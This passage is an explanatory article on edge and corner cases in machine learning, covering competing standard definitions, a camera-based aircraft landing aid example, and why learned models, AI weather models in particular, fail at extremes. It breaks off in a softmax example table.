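# Edge Cases in Machine Learning Systems: Extreme Operating Conditions, Risk Classification and Validation

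## What is an edge case, and how does it differ from a corner case or an outlier?

An edge case is a situation in which one operating condition takes an extreme or rare value. The term comes from engineering. A loudspeaker that distorts the sound only at full volume has an edge case, because one setting is at the end of its range while all other conditions are ordinary. A corner case needs two or more such conditions together. Suppose another speaker plays cleanly at full volume, with the bass at its maximum, or in humid air, but distorts when all three coincide. Testing the conditions one at a time would miss that fault. The names come from geometry. If volume runs along one side of a square and bass along the adjacent side, pushing one control to its limit leads to an edge of the square, and pushing both leads to a corner.

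An operating parameter is a measurable condition of use, such as speed or rainfall. In conventional products, the limits of a parameter's range are usually clear from the design because somebody chose them. They are harder to identify in a machine learning system, because what it can handle depends on both the limits its developers specified and the examples they happened to collect.

### Training data, distributions and the operational design domain

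A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights using examples rather than writing rules by hand. They collect examples with the right answers attached, run them through the model, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating the process many times. In what the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls offline learning, they freeze the weights at the end of development, so the model does not learn from the data it processes in service.

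One worked example in EASA's guidance on machine learning is Daedalean's landing aid for small aircraft. Its only external sensor is a camera on the aircraft's nose. A neural network locates the runway in images of 512 by 512 pixels, and conventional software uses the result to calculate how far the aircraft has strayed from its approach path. People prepared the training data by marking the four corners of the runway in every image.

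The distribution of training data describes how often each value occurs. If most of the landings in the data took place around midday, the distribution of times of day peaks in the middle and is low at both ends, so the model was trained on few images with long shadows.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system. EASA defines it as a list of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For the landing aid, the main parameters are altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, plus the brightness and contrast of the camera image. The designers intended the aid for daylight and weather clear enough to fly by sight, so a night landing is outside the ODD.

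### Definitions that disagree

*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder et al., 2024) surveys methods for finding edge cases and reports that a unified definition is hard to find. Part of the difficulty is that the threshold for "rare" depends on the system, its operational design domain (ODD), the regulator and the company's safety goals. ISO 21448, the main international standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking, sets no threshold.

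DIN SAE SPEC 91381, a 2019 glossary for the testing of automated vehicles, defines edge cases by difficulty. An edge case arises when the extreme value, or even the mere presence, of one or more parameters produces a condition that "challenges the capabilities of the system" (quoted in Kalisvaart, 2021, *Topics to be addressed for edge cases*, notes from a European workshop).

The British standards body BSI began with a similar definition but later changed it. *Edge case* (2022), an entry in BSI's vocabulary, lists all four versions. The January 2020 version defined an edge case as a scenario in which extreme or rare conditions challenged the system. The June 2020 version removed the requirement that the system be challenged and defined an edge case as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario", wording that BSI kept through March 2022. A car that drives faultlessly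 through a freak hailstorm has therefore met an edge case under the later versions but not under the first.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper defines an edge case as a situation that occurs rarely on a given ODD parameter, meaning "low representation of the associated value in the distribution for that parameter". The definition sets no threshold for "low" and doesn't mention extremity or difficulty. Issue 02, whose release the aviation news outlet AIN (2024) reported in March 2024, is early guidance, not binding law. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03, with comments due by August 12, 2026, and has separately proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act.

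Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, described edge cases to a NASA workshop on autonomy as surprises, "the stuff you didn't think of" (Koopman, 2018). A longer definition by Koopman and colleagues, which Rahmani and colleagues reproduce, calls an edge case a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. "Rare" here covers situations that the requirements left out but that a full-scale fleet will meet often enough to be a problem. How often a fleet meets a situation depends on its size. *Narrowing down edge cases* (Antona-Makoshi and Taniguchi, 2021) cites a calculation by Saigol and Peters in which an event affects one driver in a million each year. Across 30 million vehicles, that makes 30 events a year.

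These definitions mix four ideas. A value may be extreme, meaning near the end of its parameter's range. It may be rare in the data. The situation may be hard for the system, or its designers may have failed to foresee it. The four often coincide, which is why people slide from one to another, but they can also come apart:

- Rare without being extreme: if the landing aid's developers flew only in the mornings and late afternoons, noon would be an edge case under EASA's definition although it sits in the middle of the range.
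- Extreme without being rare: a flying school that lands towards the setting sun every evening would supply plenty of low-sun images.
- Rare without being hard: *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives the example of an aircraft that suddenly enters the view of a car's camera. The car's software may be unable to predict it, but it seldom matters to the driving.
- Unforeseen without staying rare: electric scooters were new to the designers of automated cars when they first appeared on the streets, and soon became common.

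Rarity is ambiguous, because a condition can be rare in the training data but common in use. Developers who recorded landings mostly at midday would have few images of low sun, but a pilot who flies home to a west-facing runway in winter might see it every week.

Definitions of a corner case also differ on whether each condition must be rare on its own. In the DIN SAE glossary, each value is within the system's capabilities, and only the combination is rare and challenging. Rahmani and colleagues give a similar example that combines moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking, each of which they describe as normal. That example would not qualify under EASA's definition, which requires a corner case to be rare on every parameter considered. BSI's *Corner case* (2020) requires a rare combination of values, but the note under "edge case" in the same October 2020 release describes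 a combination of rare values. The literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) found that authors often use "corner case" and "edge case" as synonyms.

### A landing camera in low sun and fog

The landing aid shows how much the classifications can differ. It could face low sun straight ahead, fog, or both. Light and thick fog must be treated separately because flying by sight requires a minimum visibility. Light fog may leave enough, while thick fog takes the aircraft outside the ODD. The table is based on the assumptions that low sun and fog are each scarce in the data and that the designers foresaw each one separately, since time of day and weather are on their list of parameters.

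| Situation | EASA, Issue 02 | BSI, since June 2020 | DIN SAE SPEC 91381 | Koopman's "surprise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun, clear air | Edge case | Edge case | Edge case only if the system struggles | No |
| Light fog, high sun | Edge case | Edge case | Edge case only if the system struggles | No |
| Thick fog, high sun | Outlier, outside the ODD | Edge case | Edge case, if the camera loses the runway | No |
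| Low sun and light fog | Corner case | Corner case | Corner case if the system copes with each alone but struggles with both | Only if nobody considered the pair |
| Low sun and thick fog | Infeasible corner case | Corner case | Edge case, if the fog alone defeats the camera | No |

Corner cases matter in practice because a system can handle two conditions separately but fail when they occur together. For example, a camera might detect a runway in low sun or in light fog, but lose it when sunlight scatters off the fog droplets and fills the image with glare. Engineers who varied one parameter at a time would record two passes and miss the failure.

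The line between one parameter and two is not always clear. When the sun is low, the time of day and the brightness of the image change together, and both are on the landing aid's list. A strict reading of EASA's definition would make a clear, sunny evening a corner case, because it is rare on two parameters. BSI's definition avoids this with the word "independent", since brightness depends on the position of the sun. The classification therefore depends partly on how finely the engineers divided the operating conditions into parameters.

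### Outliers, inliers and novelties

EASA's glossary defines several terms related to the edge case, most of them by reference to the boundary of the ODD. An outlier is data outside the range of at least one ODD parameter. For the landing aid, an image taken in thick fog or during a night landing is an outlier. An edge case in EASA's sense lies inside the boundary, in a thinly populated part of the permitted range, and the system is supposed to work there. The developer must therefore make the system perform in an edge case, whereas for an outlier the task is to detect and manage it. An infeasible corner case is a combination of rare values that was never part of the intended function, so it also lies outside the ODD.

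An inlier is an error that looks like good data. EASA's example is a value in the wrong units. A temperature of 30 degrees Fahrenheit, just below freezing, becomes a warm summer day if it is recorded as 30 degrees Celsius, and a check on the permitted range will not catch the error. Inliers arise from how data is handled and don't involve an unusual situation in the world.

Novelty means data that fall within the ODD under its existing parameters but would fall outside it if the engineers had described the situation properly, with at least one more parameter. Suppose snow covers a runway and the sky then clears. All eight parameters, including altitude, time of day, weather and brightness, could be within range, since none of them covers what is on the ground. If the engineers added snow cover to the list and restricted the aid to bare runways, the same image would become an outlier. EASA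 attributes novelties in general to a lack of characterisation of the ODD, which makes them similar to Koopman's surprises in that the gap is in the designers' description.

Out-of-distribution data come from a different distribution than the training data, whereas an outlier falls outside written limits. EASA expects data from another time or environment to often be out of distribution. Landings in a region with unfamiliar terrain could therefore be out of distribution even if every parameter stayed within its range. Researchers also call a single input out-of-distribution when it is unlike those in the training data. Nominal data are the ordinary operating data that remain inside the ODD after engineers set aside the edge cases, corner cases, inliers and mathematical irregularities.

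### Why the choice of definition matters

If "edge case" means a situation that challenges the system, nobody can give a manufacturer a definitive list of edge cases to test, because whether a situation qualifies depends on the result of the test. The list would also vary between products. A participant in the workshop that Kalisvaart documented pointed out that an edge case for one vehicle model might not be one for another, and the same should hold for two versions of one model with different training. However, the definition spares engineers from spending effort on unusual but harmless situations. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* defends a version of it, reserving the term "corner case" for a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern system cannot predict.

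Developers can measure how rare a situation is before they test the model, and EASA's procedure relies on this. Applicants identify edge-case and corner-case data while they are still defining the ODD, and later verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions, which include both kinds of case. But rarity depends on the data set. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines corner cases by their low density in the training data, and accepts that a situation stops being a corner case once developers add it to that data. A manufacturer could therefore shorten its list of corner cases by collecting more images, but only a test could show whether the model then handled those situations any better.

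Extreme values can also be inspected in advance if someone fixes the range. Antona-Makoshi and Taniguchi propose fixing it from measurements of real traffic. Their slides plot the sideways speed of vehicles at the 99th, 99.7th and 99.999th percentiles. The choice among these percentiles cannot be settled by traffic data alone, because it depends on what counts as reasonably foreseeable and how much risk society accepts.

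Defining an edge case by an extreme or rare parameter value is therefore more workable, since engineers can look for such values first and then find out whether the system handles them. Surprise cannot be a criterion for a test list, because a situation that somebody has written down is no longer a surprise. However, every such list will miss the situations that nobody anticipated. Koopman warned in the same slides that test tracks and simulators only test "things you have thought of".

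## Why is the behaviour of learned models hard to predict at extremes?

Engineers can predict what conventional software will do in an extreme condition by looking up the relevant rule. If a programmer has set a van's speed limiter to cut in at 100 km/h, the code determines what happens at 99 and at 101. A neural network's weights contain no separate rule for any condition, so developers have to infer its behaviour from the examples they trained and tested it on. That inference is weak at the extremes, partly because of simple arithmetic and partly because of how networks extend their outputs beyond the data.

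### Rare conditions barely move the average error

Training reduces a model's average error on the training examples, and developers then usually judge the model by its average error on a test set, which contains examples they kept out of training. A condition that appears in only a tiny share of the examples has little effect on either average.

Tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations (figure cited in Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*). Suppose a weather model has an error of e in ordinary weather and 2e in cyclones. Its average error is 0.995e + 0.005 × 2e = 1.005e, only 0.5% higher than if its error were e everywhere. A second model with an error of 1.01e everywhere would have a higher average error, even though its error in cyclones would be about half as large.

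Chalumeau and colleagues compared two AI weather models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3. Their scores differed by about 1% when averaged over the globe. In the regions around cyclones, GenCast scored 3–5% better for forecasts from one day to about nine days ahead. But it underestimated the storms' peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did, out to about six days. A better score around cyclones therefore did not guarantee better forecasts of peak winds, which cause much of the damage.

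An event can also be rare because of its path rather than its strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reassessed Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI model, on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse when a cyclone turned suddenly, a rare event that occurred with Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Choosing a model by its average track error would therefore have meant using the less accurate one for Khanun.

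Developers can give rare examples more weight in training or repeat them, but this helps only if the examples exist. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record, so there is no example to weight or repeat.

### With many parameters, an unusual value is normal

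Suppose a system has 100 independent operating parameters, and each is in its usual range 99% of the time. All of them are in range together about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power 100). Exactly one is out of range another 37% of the time, and two or more are out for the remaining 26%. If being out of range counts as rare, the system spends more time in edge and corner cases than in ordinary conditions. With eight parameters, as in the landing aid's list, all are in range 92% of the time.

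Real parameters are seldom independent. Heavy rain also darkens the sky and wets the road, so rare values tend to occur together. If 100 parameters were each out of range 1% of the time, and always at the same moments, conditions would be ordinary 99% of the time and unusual in every respect for the other 1%. The average number of parameters out of range would still be one, the same as if they were independent.

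The geometry of the data creates a similar problem. The convex hull of a data set is the shape a rubber sheet would take if stretched around all the data points. A model can in principle handle an input inside the hull by blending the examples that surround it, but it has to extrapolate for an input outside. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Balestriero and colleagues that a new input with many dimensions very probably lies outside the hull. The landing aid's input has many dimensions, since even its modest image has 262,144 pixels.

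Networks often do well on test inputs of this size, so they do not necessarily fail on inputs outside the hull. Such inputs are too common for this to be a very useful warning, which leaves developers without a simple boundary between safe interpolation and risky extrapolation. For their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a stricter and simpler criterion, which counts an input as outside the training data when at least one variable falls outside its range in that data.

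### Straight lines and false confidence far from the data

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and output zero otherwise. Between the ReLUs, the network computes weighted sums. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, computes a final score for each category. The softmax function turns these scores into confidences that add up to 1 by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

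Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of such a classifier generally tends to 1 as an input is scaled up. The argument has five steps:

1. Each ReLU is either on or off. While none of them switches, every score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, so it changes along a straight line.
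2. A network has finitely many ReLUs and so finitely many on-off patterns. The patterns divide all possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides and no dents.
3. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves outward along a ray. A ray that leaves a region without dents cannot enter it again, so it eventually reaches a region that it never leaves.
4. In that last region, the score of category k is α(v · x) + a, where the weights v and the constant a are fixed for that category. Each score therefore rises or falls at a constant rate as α grows.
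5. If no two categories have identical weights there, then for almost any x one category has the highest rate. Its lead over the others grows without limit, and softmax turns an unlimited lead into a confidence that tends to 1.

Hein and colleagues consider the condition in the fifth step very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

Suppose that along one ray, from α = 1 outward, category A has score 2α − 1 and category B has score α + 1. A's lead is then α − 2, and the confidence in A is 1/(1 + e^−(α − 2)).

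| Scale α | Score of A | Score of B | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 95.3% |
| 10 | 19 | 11 | 99.97% |
| 20 | 39 | 21 | 99.999998% |

If all the training examples lie near α = 1, the classifier's confidence is low close to the data and close to 100% at α = 20, where there are no examples. Its confidence at α = 20 would be the same whether the correct class there was A, B or neither.

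A common way to reduce a classifier's overconfidence is to divide all its scores by a constant, the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the confidence at α = 20 drops to 86%, but by α = 100 it is back at 99.99%. Hein and colleagues conclude that neither this rescaling nor an option to reject low-confidence inputs can solve the problem. A detector for unfamiliar inputs that relied on the classifier's confidence would fail to flag these inputs.

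The theorem requires inputs that can grow indefinitely. Pixel values have a maximum, so it does not apply directly to the landing aid's camera. It matters more for inputs with no upper limit, such as sums of money. The proof also does not cover networks that use curved activation functions instead of ReLUs, as is common in current language models.

Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training examples of image classifiers. They trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over the categories, both on those images and on the nearby variants they could find that made it most confident. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated images, with similar error on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra category to the classifier. In a ReLU network, this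 category dominates the original ones far from the training data, which provably prevents arbitrarily high confidence in them. Both methods address the classifier's confidence, but neither makes its choice among the original categories more accurate far from the training data.

Many models output a quantity, such as a distance, rather than a category. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on curved functions and found that the outputs became straight lines almost immediately beyond the training range. A line fitted to the outputs along a direction away from the origin always explained more than 99% of their variation. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Xu and colleagues also proved that the outputs of a two-layer network approach a line, under idealised assumptions that include infinite width.

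By a rule of thumb, a car's braking distance in metres is the square of its speed in km/h divided by 200, which gives 50 metres at 100 km/h and 200 metres at 200 km/h. Suppose a network has learned this curve perfectly up to 100 km/h but continues from there in a straight line at the slope it has reached, one metre per km/h. It would pass every test below 100 km/h, but at 200 km/h it would predict 150 metres, which is 50 metres too short.

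Xu and colleagues also found that a ReLU network can extrapolate a linear function if the training data cover all directions from the origin. Errors outside the training data were much larger when they held one input dimension constant in training, or restricted some dimensions to positive or negative values. Designers can also build the function's nonlinearity into the network. This worked for finding shortest paths in graphs larger than those in training, and for predicting how bodies move under their mutual forces. However, it requires designers to know the shape of the function in advance, and people often use machine learning because they don't know it.

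### Equal test scores, different models

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Both models may pass the same test with the same score, because many functions fit the data about equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named this problem underspecification. The training data and the test do not determine which model the developers get, and models with equal test scores can behave differently under stress.

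Suppose two training runs produced two versions of the landing aid. The first locates the runway mainly by its painted markings, and the second by the contrast between dark tarmac and pale grass. Both work at midday, with equal test scores. In low sun, glare may wash out the markings but leave the contrast visible. If a dry summer has bleached the tarmac or rain has darkened the grass, the second version may do worse. Developers who tested only at midday would have no grounds for choosing between the versions, and might not know that they differ.

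A shortage of extreme examples makes a large error at the extremes more likely. Underspecification, which often occurs alongside that shortage, makes it uncertain which error a particular model will make, so a result for one version may not carry over to the next. To allow for this, Sun and colleagues trained five copies of each model in their cyclone experiment from different random starting weights.

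Comparing several models partly helps, because disagreement between them can indicate that the data are not enough to determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that three AI weather models from different developers tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events, and suggested that biases from their shared training data may be the reason.

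### Combinations and feedback

Every input variable can be within its usual range while the combination is new. In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai nearly twice the highest 12-hour rainfall in the training data for that area. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that the northward wind and the humidity over the city were both near the top of their ranges but not unprecedented. Together they carried more moisture north than any weather in the region's training data, which a check of each variable's range would have missed.

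Collecting more data is a slow way to cover the missing combinations of parameter values. With 100 parameters there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. If each parameter independently takes a rare value 1% of the time, a data set of 100,000 examples contains about ten cases of any given pair of rare values. The expected number for any given group of three is 0.1, so most groups of three rare values never appear. Xu and colleagues mention a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so a camel anywhere else is a missing combination.

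A system's own actions can also change its later inputs. Suppose an autopilot follows the landing aid. A small error in the estimated position of the runway moves the aircraft sideways, and the next image shows the runway from an angle that is less common in the training data. The error on that image may be larger, which would move the aircraft further. Tests on stored images cannot reveal this problem because the images do not change in response to the system's actions.

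AI weather models have a comparable loop inside each forecast, even though their output does not affect the weather. FourCastNet, the model in Sun and colleagues' cyclone experiment, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses that prediction as the input for the next six hours. A five-day forecast needs 20 such steps. If each step enlarged an error by 10%, the error would grow to 6.7 times its original size. Sun and colleagues had to add random noise to the inputs during training to keep the forecasts stable. Even so, a few forecasts of extreme storms became unstable and eventually broke down.

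### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting has produced some of the clearest measurements of how learned models behave at extremes. Decades of data exist, and every forecast can soon be checked against the actual weather. Researchers can also compare learned models with physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere and so do not depend on similar weather having occurred before.

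Sun and colleagues tested extrapolation by removing the strongest storms from the training data. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at sea level, so they removed every training sample from 1979–2015 in which this pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This excluded a quarter of the samples and nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three grades of hurricane strength.

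A model trained without strong cyclones might do worse simply because it has less data. To control for this, Sun and colleagues made a training set of the same size by removing samples at random while keeping the strong cyclones. They made two more sets by removing strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Including the full data and the set with no strong cyclones, there were five training sets. They trained five copies of the model on each, for a total of 25 models.

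The test covered 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h within 24 hours in 2023. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts by the models trained on full or randomly reduced data reached the Category 5 threshold, about a day late. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then strengthen slowly, with pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster using them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output would have suggested that the forecast was wrong.

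The pattern held across all 20 storms. When the forecast began after a storm had already passed the 988 hPa threshold, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken towards the intensities in their training data. Yet they performed about as well as the models trained on the full data on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones. The failure therefore did not show up in the usual scores, which is a clear example of the averaging problem.

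Removing strong storms from only one basin harmed the forecasts much less. The models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still forecast that those storms would intensify, and many predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the models trained on full data. Results for the North Atlantic were similar. The models had learned much of what they needed from strong storms in other basins, even though the inputs implicitly encode location and the models could have tied what they learned to one ocean.

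The transfer depended on the kind of storm. The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa from mid-latitude storms. Those storms draw their energy from a different process and have a different relation between pressure and wind, and they did not help. Whether an event is new to a model therefore depends on more than the value of one parameter.

Sun and colleagues also checked a physical rule that ties the winds around a cyclone to its pressure. The models broke this rule near the storm centres whether or not their training data included strong cyclones, so the missing examples, rather than the broken rule, explain the difference between them. The experiment covered only one model and one type of weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the limitation because they learn in the same basic way, but had not tested any.

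### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues compared existing models on many more events without retraining them. They took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month. They then collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were fewer independent events than records, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

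The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather, and FuXi, developed by a team in Shanghai. The physics-based comparison was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all weather in 2020, the AI models beat HRES at nearly all lead times, except that Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest gap in forecasts for the next few days.

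The AI models also predicted too few records, and their temperature forecasts were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The straight-line results for simple ReLU networks would instead suggest predictions that keep rising past that value. Large weather models have other components and take many steps per forecast, so theory about small networks is a poor guide to the direction of their errors.

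Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). In the same article, Leonardo Olivetti, a doctoral researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, noted that the three AI models belonged to an older generation.

### Forecasting an average or a range of outcomes

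Later in 2026 several groups challenged the conclusion that AI models cannot forecast record-breaking weather. Their main objection is that the older models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, each forecast a single value per place and time, and training on squared error pushes that value towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 41 °C and today's conditions lead to 38 °C half the time and 42 °C the other half. The forecast that minimises the expected squared error is the average, 40 °C. When the record is broken, this forecast is two degrees too low, and a test restricted to record days leaves out the days when it is two degrees too high.

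*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the average would underpredict such a selection of events, and by more as the events become more extreme. The pattern that Zhang and colleagues took as a sign of failed extrapolation can therefore arise even when extrapolation has not failed. HRES, by contrast, simulates one possible course of the weather and does not smooth out the peaks as an average does.

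Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They also counted false alarms, and compared GraphCast and HRES on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES still performed better. However, those checks compared an average with a single simulated outcome.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, compared the same three AI models and HRES after converting each model's forecasts into a range of outcomes with probabilities. They based the conversion on what had happened when that model produced higher or lower values. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same year they scored, so the result measures the information in the forecasts. A forecaster reading the raw temperatures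 at the time would still have seen values that were too low.

Newer AI models produce the range of possible outcomes directly, as an ensemble of several dozen forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's score by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%.

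Between 39% and 45% of the heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Part of the AI models' advantage is easy to obtain by other means. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, its share fell to 9–16%. The correction also improved the ensemble's Brier score by 14%, but the AI models still scored better.

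The choice of reference data affects these rankings. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. It contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the two AI models no longer had a consistent advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better again, by 7–19%. Their lead on record heat is therefore probably real, though smaller than the headline figures.

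Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one at higher thresholds, using temperatures and wind speeds well beyond the old record and lead times of two to ten days. For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage grew as the threshold moved further past the record, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many records broken by a wide margin. For wind, their advantage shrank with more extreme thresholds and longer lead times.

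Cyclone forecasts show a similar split between quantities. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better track forecasts than the physics-based ensemble. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated the peak winds, and the physics-based ensemble came closer. As of late 2026, how well AI weather models handle extremes depends on the quantity, the lead time and the kind of forecast, which is one reason why nobody can infer it from an average score.

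### Local records and global ones

The good results on record heat do not contradict the failure on unseen cyclones. Records in these comparisons are local, so a temperature that has never occurred in London may be ordinary in Madrid. The models could have learned from hotter places, just as training on strong cyclones in one ocean helped them forecast storms in another.

Sun and colleagues tested this explanation on the Dubai storm. Rain over the area peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the previous maximum there in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought at least as much rain. Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rain in those storms at 30 mm but left the Dubai data unchanged. Its forecast for Dubai then fell to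 slightly above 30 mm. It still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, and its global scores barely changed.

This kind of learning has been called translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker events, and it has limits. In the 2020–2023 test data, the five heaviest rainfalls from comparable storms reached 90–100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast predicted peaks of only 30–60 mm for them, even though its training data included one storm with 126 mm.

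Rarity and spectral bias both contributed to such shortfalls. Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn large-scale patterns more readily than fine detail, which smooths out sharp peaks of rain. FuXi forecast only about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead, but the same network, with the same training data, forecast 44 mm one day ahead, more than any local value in that data. More examples of heavy rain might therefore help FuXi less than a training method that preserves small-scale detail.

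The cyclone experiment remains the most direct evidence on how models handle events stronger than any comparable event anywhere in the data. The 2026 ensemble comparisons did not remove any events from the training data. Wessel and colleagues state that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they recommend removal experiments to test for them.

### Specialised data, hybrid models and simulated storms

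If missing or scarce examples cause the failures, better examples should reduce them. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a global model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. The model has run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it. It forecast cyclone intensity better than HAFS, a specialised regional model, although its input grid was far coarser. The tendency of other AI models to underestimate cyclone winds is therefore avoidable. But the database contains only past storms, so the result does not show how the model would handle a storm stronger than any of them.

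Hybrid models use equations for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere and a neural network for the rest, in the hope that the equations will remain valid outside the range of the training data. NeuralGCM is the best-known example, and *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes an earlier test of it under warmer oceans. With the sea surface 1 or 2 degrees warmer, the model reproduced several effects that physics-based models predict, but at 4 degrees it diverged from them. The equations seem to have extended the range in which the model behaved as expected, but that range was still limited, perhaps because the learned part still depended on its training data.

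Developers could also train models on simulated extremes, which Zhang and colleagues recommend along with hybrid models and methods from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare magnitudes. Physics-based climate models can generate many plausible events that have never occurred. Sun and colleagues also favour physics-based simulations over storms from generative AI models, which had not been shown to produce realistic events beyond their training data. They warn that inserting an artificial cyclone into an otherwise realistic global weather pattern could cause unphysical forecasts.

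One way to avoid the insertion problem is to start from a real storm. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes to the initial weather conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, that would produce a chosen outcome. The altered storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, but its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They obtained similar results from four other Atlantic hurricanes and suggest synthetic training data as one use. Such storms are only as realistic as the weather model that generates them, and there are no observations to check them against when the event has never happened.

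## What happens when an input fits none of the system's categories?

A classifier can only choose from its label set, the fixed list of categories that its developers gave it. If a car's software has only the labels "vehicle", "bicycle" and "pedestrian", it will label a deer as one of the three. A weather model, by contrast, outputs numbers, so it can at least forecast a value that has never occurred.

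### Why every object receives a known label

Softmax divides a total confidence of 1 among the labels. With n labels and a score z for each, the confidence in label k is

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

This leaves nothing for "none of these". The software then usually outputs the label with the highest confidence. The scores below are invented.

| Object | Scores (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian) | Confidences | Label |
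|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6, 3, 2 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | Vehicle |
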